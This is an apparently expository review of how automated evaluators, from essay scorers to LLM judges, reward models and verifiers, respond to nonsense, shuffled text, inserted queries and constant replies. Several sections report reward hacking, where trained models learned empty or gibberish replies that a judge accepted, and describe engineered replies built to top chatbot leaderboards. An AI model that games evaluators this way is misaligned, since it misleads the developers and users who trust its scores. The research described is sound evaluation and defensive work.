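ETS's detector is reasonable for exam security because it catches the known attack, almost never flags other essays, and sends the essays it flags to a person. But the regression still gives BABEL essays a 3, 4 or 5, so the fault they exposed remains. The detector also means that BABEL essays no longer work as a test, because a scorer that rejects them may only have a filter that recognises them. A researcher would need new nonsense from a different generator to learn more about the scorer.

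### Which words earned the marks?

Perelman's explanation for the high scores came from ETS's published descriptions of e-rater. Neural essay scorers have no list of named features, so Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, calculated how much each word contributed to the score. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty essay, moves in small steps towards the real one, and adds up each word's effect on the score along the way. The words' contributions sum to the final score, and some can be negative.

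They tested two research models trained on a public set of school essays. SkipFlow was designed to track coherence through an essay, and MANN compares an essay with stored examples of each grade. The inputs included 15 BABEL samples. One of them, submitted as a story about patience, scored 22 out of 30 from SkipFlow and 18 from MANN. Three real essays reproduced in the paper scored 20, 24 and 28 from SkipFlow and 18, 18 and 22 from MANN. The nonsense sample scored higher than one real essay on SkipFlow and tied with two on MANN, though these examples are illustrations and not a random sample.

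In MANN, the words "forbearance", "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the essay's score, contrary to the common belief that scorers reward obscure vocabulary. More common words such as "establishment" and "celebration" raised it. This does not refute Perelman, because e-rater's published features did reward rare words, and 15 samples are very few. The difference between MANN and e-rater means that two scorers can overrate the same nonsense for different reasons, so a researcher can't infer the reason from the score.

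Word order had little effect on either model's scores. When Parekh and colleagues shuffled all the words of real essays, SkipFlow's scores changed by about 7% and MANN's by about 1%. They also rebuilt an essay from only the 40% of its words that contributed most. SkipFlow gave the result 21, one point more than the original, and MANN gave both versions 18. They call this "word-soup" scoring.

### Shuffled sentences

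Other researchers were finding the same insensitivity to word order in general language classifiers. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested models that classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair, moving every word from its original position. In one pair, the first sentence became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". RoBERTa, a leading model of the time, still classified it as implying a similarly scrambled sentence about boats being close to bars and restaurants.

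In the paper's best-known result, RoBERTa correctly labelled at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the pairs in a standard test set, compared with 90.6% accuracy on the originals. This figure exaggerates the problem, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts on every pair. A better measure is the share of shuffled versions labelled correctly when the model had been right about the original. For RoBERTa this was 70.7%, where random guessing would give 33% and ignoring word order completely would give 100%. RoBERTa was also confident in these answers, which a guessing model would not be.

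Two human experts labelled 200 of the shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. The comparison favours RoBERTa, because the researchers had picked only shuffled pairs that it labelled correctly. Still, the experts evidently found the text close to unreadable.

Even a classifier trained to judge grammar can miss disorder when short phrases survive. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports a test on sentences whose words had been shuffled in chunks of three. A standard classifier accepted 185 of 967 such sentences as grammatical. With two-word chunks it accepted 114. (Both this paper and Sinha and colleagues reduced the problem by including shuffled text in training.)

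### Nonsense and automatic metrics

These classifiers only label sentences, but similar language models underlie automatic metrics that grade translations, summaries and other generated text. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether these metrics had the same weakness. They scored human-written text, damaged it in a known way and scored it again. A metric failed if it did not give the damaged version a worse score.

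MAUVE compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones, and its score can depend heavily on where nonsense appears. The researchers replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens. When MAUVE used GPT-2 to represent the texts, its score fell by 1.3% if the random tokens came at the start, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. MAUVE represents each passage by the model's state at the final token, and GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby words. With RoBERTa in place of GPT-2, the score fell by at least 89% wherever the nonsense was.

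He et al. also built nonsense passages by joining common four-token phrases from Wikipedia in random order. They scored these by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability. The table shows perplexity with the sign reversed, so a score closer to zero is better.

| Text | Score from GPT-2 | Score from RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia passages | −25.6 | −3.0 |
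| Random phrases from the 10 most common | −4.5 | −1.1 |
| Random phrases from the 50 most common | −11.6 | −2.5 |
| Random phrases from the 100 most common | −18.2 | −4.0 |

GPT-2 gave all three kinds of nonsense better scores than real text, and RoBERTa did so for two. The last words of a common phrase are easy to predict from the first ones, and that outweighed the lack of any connection between phrases. Metrics for translation and summarisation did not have this problem, probably because they compare the text with a source or a reference, which random phrases do not match.

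Giving an evaluator the source document did not always stop it from scoring empty text highly. UniEval scores a summary by asking a trained model yes-or-no questions about it. He et al. replaced the summaries with a fixed sentence stating that the answer was yes and that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant. UniEval gave this sentence an average of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for the real summaries. ROUGE-L, an older metric that counts word overlap with reference summaries, gave the fixed sentence less than half the score it gave the real ones. Older metrics are not better overall, though. BLEU, another overlap metric, passed every translation test in the study but agrees less well with human judgements than the newer metrics do.

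Researchers still use this kind of test. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses language models to write texts with six levels of damage to the meaning, to test whether a metric's score falls as the damage increases.

### Language-model scorers in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests suggest that scorers built on large language models resist the crudest of these tricks. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested their company's system for scoring short answers about workplace and study dilemmas. GPT-5-series models extract features from each answer, and a regression turns the features into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 student answers in several ways.

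| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added that names the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| 30% of characters corrupted | 2.98 |
| 50% of characters corrupted | 1.70 |

Repeating the answer lowered the score, whereas in an earlier study of a transformer-based scorer it added 0.93 of a point on a six-point scale. The system also penalised off-topic answers heavily. The stock phrase, which is closest to what a coached student might do, still raised the score slightly.

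Very short replies can cause a different error. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) gave a language-model grader replies such as "Solution" and "I don't know", along with instructions to mark the answer correct. The grader rejected over 90% of them. When it failed to reject one, it sometimes filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer and credited the student with it.

A 2025 competition in summarising meetings accidentally tested evaluators on fluent text with the wrong content. Its organisers discovered that 45 sets of minutes written by GPT-4 had been paired with the wrong meetings. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports that almost all the metrics and language-model scores were much lower for these minutes. The exception was the score for grammaticality, which the mismatch should not affect.

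None of these studies gave a language-model scorer a whole essay of grammatical nonsense. Padding leaves a real answer in place, corrupted characters destroy the grammar, and misplaced minutes make sense on their own. No one seems to have repeated the BABEL experiment directly on a current essay scorer yet.

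## Random words and constant replies given to language-model judges, 2024

Two experiments from late 2024 gave null controls to general language models working as judges. Alaofi and colleagues gave passages of random words to models that label search results. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted the same reply to every prompt in three chatbot benchmarks.

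### Labelling search results

Researchers who compare search engines need to know which passages are relevant to which queries. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has traditionally used trained assessors to judge relevance. In 2024, one part of TREC used an LLM instead.

Alaofi and colleagues first tried nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI on 4,222 real passages that NIST assessors had labelled from 0 to 3, with a third labelled relevant (a 2 or 3). Depending on the instructions, GPT-4o labelled 32% to 41% of the passages relevant, GPT-4 labelled 31% to 57%, and Command-R+, the larger of the two Cohere models, labelled 70% to 84%.

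The researchers read passages that the models had overrated and noticed that many contained the words of the query without answering it. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected. But a passage that shares words with a query is usually closer to its topic too, so this difference does not show that the shared words caused the mistakes.

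To create passages with no topic, the researchers sampled 100 random words from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s, for each of 53 queries. They then inserted the query, either whole or with its words scattered. The correct label is still 0 because the passages contain the query but no answer to it.

They made the same two insertions in real passages. Under each set of instructions, each model received 50 passages that both it and the NIST assessors had labelled 0.

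The three prompts required different amounts of work. The basic prompt described the scale and required only a single number. The rationale prompt required an explanation before the number. The utility prompt instructed the model to imagine writing a report on the subject and to score how well the passage matched the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it was before giving an overall score.

### How often the random words passed

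With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the label "perfectly relevant" to about 26% of the random passages that contained the full query. That label is reserved for passages that are dedicated to the query and contain the exact answer. GPT-4 made fewer such errors with the other two prompts, and fewer when the query's words were scattered. Most of the other models also made these errors to some degree, but GPT-4o made few.

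The 26% is about 14 of 53 passages, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 16% to 40%. That is enough to show that GPT-4 had a real weakness, but not to rank it against a model that failed on 20% or 35% of the passages.

GPT-4 did better with the utility prompt than with the basic prompt, though neither left it room to explain its reasoning. The basic prompt's demand for a bare number therefore probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. Perhaps the utility prompt helped by having GPT-4 score intent and trustworthiness first, but the experiment did not test this.

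The researchers also tried random passages of 200 and 400 words, still with one copy of the query. Length had no consistent effect on most models, but GPT-4 made more errors as the passages grew, even though query words made up a smaller share of the text. That share alone therefore does not explain GPT-4's errors.

Real but irrelevant passages misled the models more than random words did. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 made more frequent but milder errors on real passages than on random words. Most were labels of 1, which means that a passage seems related to the query but does not answer it. Some of these labels are defensible, because a search engine had returned the passage for that query and the passage now also contained the query. Such labels are harder to defend for random words, which is a good reason to use them even though they are an easier test.

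Comparisons between models are also less reliable on the real passages because each model had a different set. Llama 3 8B had given so few passages a label of 0 that the researchers could not fill its sample.

### Query words or fluency?

This test measures how sensitive the judges are to query words and to whether those words appear as an intact phrase. The inserted query was the only part of the passage related to the task, and GPT-4's labels changed with how it was inserted. The results do not show that the judges rewarded fluency, because a judge that did should have rated the ungrammatical random-word text lowest.

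The higher error on real passages might come from their fluency or from their subject, since they are both grammatical and closer to the subject of the query. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Comparing grammatical nonsense with a shuffled copy of it, with the query inserted in both, would separate them, but Alaofi and colleagues did not include that comparison.

### Agreement with people and error on nonsense

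Researchers usually validate a relevance judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Alaofi and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. By this measure, most of the larger models agreed with the NIST assessors about as well as human judges had agreed with one another in earlier studies.

Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, judges with higher agreement, measured by kappa, tended to make smaller errors on the tests with inserted query words. The correlation between kappa and average error was −0.678. Its square is 0.46, so differences in agreement account for less than half of the variation in error. The estimate is rough because the 27 points come from nine models, each counted three times.

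GPT-4's labels, once converted to relevant or irrelevant, matched the human labels 73% of the time with the basic prompt and 70% with the utility prompt. A researcher choosing a prompt by agreement would have picked the basic one, even though GPT-4 marked more nonsense as relevant with it. Agreement would have been a better guide for choosing between models, since GPT-4o had both high agreement and high resistance to nonsense.

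Agreement with human labels may not reveal this fault because it is an average over whichever passages people labeled. If 10 passages in a set of 1,000 are nonsense containing the query, a judge that gets all 10 wrong loses only one percentage point of accuracy. If the set contains no nonsense, the fault doesn't lower accuracy at all.

Random-word passages are rare in practice, but the weakness they reveal still matters. Search engines return many irrelevant passages because they contain the query's words, so a judge that overrates those words will often have to label such passages. A search model trained on those labels could learn the same preference.

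### Later tests of relevance judges

Tamber and Lin (2025) ran the closest re-test in *Illusions of Relevance*. They reused a prompt from the earlier study but sampled their random words from MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages. For each query, they used five passages made of these words and five real passages on unrelated subjects. They inserted the query, or only its main words, one to three times.

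The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave a score of 2 or 3 to at most 1% of the passages in any of these conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, gave those scores to fewer than 6% of passages, except when the query's main words came at the end of a scrambled passage. In that condition, it gave 22.3% of the passages a 2. Tamber and Lin call this result odd and do not explain it.

They also tested models built for search. A retriever finds passages in a whole collection by comparing numerical representations of the query and each passage. A reranker then scores the top 100 more carefully. Both count as learned evaluators here, and both did much worse than the LLM judges. The table shows how often each model was fooled when the query came at the start of the passage.

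| Evaluator and error | Real unrelated passage, query once | Scrambled words, query once | Real unrelated passage, query three times | Scrambled words, query three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base retriever ranks it first | 0.4% | 2.3% | 17.5% | 43.5% |
| MonoT5-large reranker ranks it first | 4.5% | 16.7% | 27.2% | 39.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge labels it 2 or 3 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
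| GPT-4o judge labels it 2 or 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When a meaningless passage contained three copies of the query, BGE-base ranked it above millions of real passages 43.5% of the time. For most of the retrievers and rerankers, nonsense was more successful than a real passage on the wrong subject. Tamber and Lin suggest that this is because a scrambled passage has no coherent subject to compete with the query. If so, fluency hurt the real passages, because a well-formed text about something else gives the model evidence against a match.

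GPT-4o was more lenient when the passage did contain an answer. When the researchers put an unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o gave it a 3 in 53.2% of cases and at least a 2 in 97.9%. The scale allows a 2 for an answer hidden among extraneous information, so only the 3s look too generous.

Small models remained easy to mislead. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* tested four open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, by putting one sentence at the start of real irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of three kinds:

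- the query itself
- a statement that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping
- an answer that avoids the query's words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger

Gemma 3 4B gave most passages a 3 when they began with the bare query. It scored the word-grouping statement about as highly as the real answer. Qwen 3 8B and Mistral 7B were fairly resistant to the bare query, and Qwen mostly gave the word-grouping statement a 0.

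Most of the models rated passages containing the real answer 1 or 2, and rarely 3. The researchers interpret this as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words. That is fair for the 1s, but a 2 seems right for an answer followed by irrelevant text. Gemma showed a clearer fault when it rated repeating the question higher than answering it.

Matching words may not be the whole explanation either. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted queries into real TREC passages in eight languages. They counted a false positive whenever the judge's label was higher than the human label.

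| Inserted text | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 26% |
| Query in English | 27% | 38% |
| Query in Russian | 30% | 35% |
| Query in Vietnamese | 31% | 36% |
| Query in Swahili | 26% | 30% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 19% and 23% for unaltered passages, which would make every increase larger.)

A Vietnamese query raised GPT-OSS-20B's error more than an English one did, even though the two share almost no words. The judges were probably responding to the query's meaning as well as its wording. To confirm that, a researcher would need to insert unrelated phrases in the same languages and check whether any foreign text has a similar effect.

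The evidence since 2024 suggests that some open models are still sensitive to inserted queries, while GPT-4o also resists random words on a second set of passages. None of these later studies tested a leading model of 2026 with random words. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so its 26% should not be used as an estimate for current judges.

### A constant reply at the top of the leaderboards

All three benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues tested use an LLM judge to rate chatbots. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares the chatbot's answer to each prompt with a reference model's answer, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer. A length-controlled version adjusts this rate to offset the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard-Auto also compares answers with a reference, while MT-Bench scores each answer from 1 to 10.

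The researchers submitted a "null model", a few lines of code that return the same text whatever the prompt. They had engineered the text for the judge, GPT-4-1106-preview (a version of GPT-4 from November 2023), without using the benchmarks' own prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Measure | Engineered constant reply | Best verified chatbot before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
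| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | Win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The reply matched the best chatbot on Arena-Hard-Auto and beat it on the other two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, its win rate was 76.9% before the correction for length, which added almost 10 points because the reply was short.

Zheng and colleagues first tested ordinary constant replies. They had ChatGPT write dozens of persuasive ones, including some that praised their own clarity and insight, and the same judge gave them win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Because these replies were fluent and confident but unrelated to the prompts, they are the better test of whether the judge rewarded fluency over content, and their low win rates suggest that it did not.

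The 86.5% measures how badly the judge could fail against someone trying to deceive it. That matters for a public leaderboard, where a high position has commercial value, and for training, where a model gets many chances to find such failures. But citing the figure as GPT-4's score for meaningless or irrelevant text in general would be wrong.

The plain replies were compared with strong reference answers, written by GPT-4-1106-preview itself. Nonsense has a better chance against weak answers, as the earlier worked example showed. If a reply beats the reference 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99) and a weak answer beats the same reference 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the Bradley-Terry formula divides the first odds by the second. This gives the reply odds of 1 to 11 against the weak answer, or a win rate of about 8%. Real judges may not follow the formula exactly, but a win rate below 1%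 on AlpacaEval 2.0 does not guarantee one below 1% elsewhere.

Agreement with human preferences also did not predict how judges would score the engineered reply. An early version scored 76.8% with GPT-4-1106-preview as the judge, but only 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. Yet Llama 3 70B matched the majority human preference 68.8% of the time on a set of AlpacaEval comparisons, almost the same as the 69.2% published for GPT-4. Llama 3 70B was still vulnerable to a version tuned against it, which scored 95.1%.

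### Null tests of newer judges

No one appears to have published a retest of the constant reply, plain or engineered, on a judge from 2025 or 2026. The scores above come from a judge that developers have since replaced, and newer judges could do better or worse.

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges with a different kind of null, a pair of identical answers for which the only correct verdict is a tie. They used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, and gave the judges either neutral or strict instructions. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B declared a tie on all 102 pairs under both sets of instructions. The 95% upper bound on their error rate is 2.9%, in line with the 3/n rule.

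A judge could pass this test by calling every comparison a tie, so Usami and colleagues also paired each good answer with a worse one of similar length and counted ties as wrong.

| Judge | Instructions | Preference between identical answers | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0% | 87.3% |
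| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0% | 79.4% |

Both judges already had perfect scores on the identical answers, so the strict instructions could not improve those scores, and they made both judges worse at choosing the better answer. The null test alone would not have shown this decline, because all four combinations of judge and instructions scored the same on it.

A smaller experiment in the same paper included empty replies. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but chose a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty replies and all 40 of two replies containing only spaces. Each of these last two sets repeated a single prompt, so the 80 failures amount to two observations. Pooling all 120 comparisons gives an error rate of 67%, which would make a problem with blank input look like a general fault in the judge.

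## Reasoning evaluators given no question or no solution, 2025 to 2026

People have much less room to disagree about whether a reply solves a mathematics problem with a known answer than about how relevant a passage is or how good a chatbot's answer is. A reply that contains no answer cannot be correct, so an evaluator that accepts it has made an error, and researchers can count such errors without human raters.

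Other controls in mathematics can be harder to mark. A solution paired with the question from another problem is wrong unless the two answers happen to match, but a solution with no question at all is less clearly wrong, because a reader can often work out what the question was. An answer key also checks only the final answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that language models sometimes reach the right answer through a faulty step, which matters for process reward models because they score the steps.

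### Removing or swapping the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models choose between solutions when part of the input is missing. The four open models tested were a Skywork process reward model in two sizes and two reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, one scoring each step and the other only the whole solution. A separate language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers checked the final answer of the solution that the reward model scored highest.

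The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four test sets ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions generated by a strong mathematics model, while the Llama models chose among 8 generated by a much weaker general-purpose model.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama, whole solution | Llama, each step |
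|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the solution removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the solution removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

(For Skywork 7B, the last two figures are recalculated from the four test sets, because the averages printed in the paper do not match them.)

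Removing the question lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 3.0 points, but the benefit of using a reward model was not always large either. Without the question, the Llama models kept 70% to 80% of that benefit and the Skywork models kept more than 80%. The Skywork estimate is rough because their whole benefit was only two or three points, and the standard error on a test set of 500 problems is about 1.6 points at 85% accuracy.

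Xu and colleagues also measured how much the smaller Skywork model's scores changed. Removing the question had the smallest effect, substituting a question from another problem had a larger one, and changing the numbers in the original question had the largest. Cutting the solution down to its final answer also had a large effect. These are absolute changes, so they do not show whether a score rose or fell.

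The researchers conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters little, but their results support only part of this. Suppose Priya's office is 4 miles from her home, and the question is how far she travels in three trips there and back. One wrong solution calculates 4 + 4 = 8 and then 8 × 3 = 26, while another calculates 4 × 3 = 12. A reader can spot the mistake in 8 × 3 = 26 without the question, but needs the question to see that 4 × 3 = 12 leaves out the trips home. If most of the wrong solutions contain visible slips like the first, a reward model can choose well without the question, and so could a careful person.

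Swapping the question is a better test of whether a reward model uses it. With the wrong question, every candidate solution is wrong, so a sound evaluator has no basis for preferring any of them and should do about as well as using no reward model. Three of the four models did roughly that, so they evidently used the question when they had one. Skywork 1.5B kept about half its advantage, which suggests that it scored solutions partly without regard to the question.

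### Replies with no solution in them

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a developer trains a model on problems with known answers, and a verifier checks each reply against the reference answer. Simple rule-based verifiers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected format, so some developers use an LLM judge instead.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered from a failed training run that an LLM judge can mark replies correct when they contain no solution. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and the 7B model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When they tested the trained model on 5,000 other questions, it gave the same two-word opening and no solution 94% of the time. Nearly all its other replies were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

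The paper compares this run with one that did not fail this way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a model trained against a model-based verifier began producing empty symbols and gibberish without prompting from the researchers.

Zhao and colleagues then used the accident as the basis for a null control. They wrote ten constant replies. Four were just a space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings that announce a solution but give none of it. They submitted each reply to about 18,000 questions from five test sets. The judge saw the question, the reference answer and the reply, and its instructions were to answer "NO" if the solution was unclear or incomplete, so the correct verdict was always "NO".

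The table gives the false positive rate, averaged over the ten replies, for seven of the judges. The last column gives the highest rate for any one reply on any one test set.

| Judge | General subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
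| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |

Averages can hide a serious fault, because a model in training needs to find only one reply that the evaluator often accepts. General-Verifier, a model specially trained to check answers, accepted the ten replies an average of 14.7% of the time on AIME, a set of hard competition problems. Two of the replies account for nearly all of that, with acceptance rates of 87.0% and 50.5%, while most of the others were almost never accepted.

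A judge could agree closely with human markers on ordinary answers and still accept null replies. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human markers on 500 ordinary answers, but it accepted two-thirds of the null replies overall. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.90. All these judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are not estimates for current models.

A low false positive rate can also be misleading. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest null replies in its family, but its kappa with human markers was only 0.10. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, similarly reports that AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The review finds that LLM verifiers wrongly accept answers more often than they wrongly reject them. It also reports that in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns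 fooled verifiers that write out a verdict, while verifiers that output a score directly resisted them well.

### Why would a judge accept an empty reply?

Fluency cannot explain these errors, because a reply of a single punctuation mark was often enough to cause them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judge models solve the problem themselves, compare their own answer with the reference, and report a match without properly checking the reply.

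Removing the question from the judge's prompt, while keeping the reply and the reference answer, lowered Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to 0% on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, which has more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

The mathematics results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because removing the question also makes the prompt shorter and the task simpler. The explanation fits Llama 3 8B poorly, because that model accepted 82.0% of the null replies on AIME, and a small model from 2024 would be unlikely to solve many of those problems. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 accepted more null replies on the easy GSM8K problems than on AIME, as the explanation predicts, but Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite.

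Removing the question is still an easy precaution when a mathematics judge has a reference answer. It is less suitable for open-ended answers, where the judge may need the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict was less dependable. Zhao and colleagues had each judge reason and give a verdict five times, then took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-72B's overall false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

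### Training on null examples

The researchers also tried to repair the judge by adding null examples to its training data. They started with an existing set of 160,000 replies that Qwen2.5-72B had labelled correct or incorrect. For 20,000 of the questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new step-by-step solution, and the researchers kept only its first sentence, which usually restated the task. They labelled all 20,000 sentences "NO", checked that none matched the ten test replies, and trained a new judge on the combined data.

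An earlier team had trained a judge on the original 160,000 examples, so that judge is a baseline for measuring how much the null examples added. All three judges below started from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training of the judge | Average false positive rate | Worst case | Kappa with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
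| The same plus 20,000 null examples | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came before the null examples were added. Some of it may be due to the prompt, because the two trained judges used different instructions from the untrained one. The null examples then removed most of the remaining errors without making the judge noticeably worse at ordinary marking. Nearly all of this gain was on NaturalReasoning, where the average rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. A 32-billion-parameter version with the same training had a slightly higher overall rate of 0.8%.

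The added examples were all openings of solutions, so the judge might still accept other kinds of nonsense. Zhao and colleagues also do not report training another model against the repaired judge, which would have been the most direct check because the original fault appeared during training.

*RRM* (2024) had already proposed changing the data. It points out that if 80% of winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. As in the earlier toy example, the training data must include cases where that shortcut fails.

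*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) takes another approach and corrects the reward for the verifier's known error rates. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the standard correction for random errors is:

corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (1 − a − b)

The verdict is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, an accepted answer receives 1.17 and a rejected one receives −0.5. Wrong answers then average 0 and right ones average 1, as they should.

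But if the verifier accepts one particular empty reply 90% of the time, the corrected reward for that reply averages 1, the same as for a right answer. A correction based on overall error rates works when the errors are random, but it does not stop a model from learning to produce the replies that cause them.

### Two process reward models

Unlike the judges in the last experiments, process reward models usually have no reference answer and must assess the reasoning itself. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, Skywork's 7B model and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on altered versions of solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first error in each solution.

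GPT-4o made and checked the alterations, and the researchers inspected any pair whose score moved by more than 0.5. Skywork and Qwen both score from 0 to 1. For Skywork, the researchers used the final step's score, which estimates the chance of success. For Qwen, which looks for the first error, they used the lowest score of any step.

| Alteration | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
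|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question from another problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The top four changes preserve the meaning and had almost no effect on either model's scores. The models responded less consistently to the real faults. Qwen's average score fell by 0.85 when the numbers changed, so its original average must have been at least 0.85. If the researchers used similar solutions in the other tests, Qwen's average was still above 0.5 for solutions that belonged to another question.

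Skywork's result on that test is unclear. The main text says Skywork reliably caught the mismatch, with most scores falling by about 0.8, while Qwen largely missed it. The averages in the appendix, used in the table above, suggest the opposite. Given Skywork's average there and its standard deviation of 0.25, at most about 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. Skywork's average and standard deviation are identical for the swapped and removed questions, so one pair may be a copying error.

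Skywork's drop of 0.20 when the question was missing is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that the same model chose solutions almost as well without it, if removing the question lowers every candidate's score by a similar amount. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that a shared shift leaves the ranking unchanged.

It is also hard to decide how much a false assumption should lower a score. In the paper's example, a sentence added to a remainder problem assumes that two quantities are both greater than 20. If no later step uses the assumption, the final answer could still be right. In that case, a small drop in score is reasonable for Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, and a large drop is reasonable for Qwen, which checks for faulty steps.

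### Fluency detectors or separate blind spots?

The models are stable when only the style changes but unreliable when the logic changes. Tiwari and colleagues call this pattern a "fluency-logic dissociation" and suggest that the models mainly detect text that sounds like reasoning. Alternatively, each model may check some aspects of the logic and miss others.

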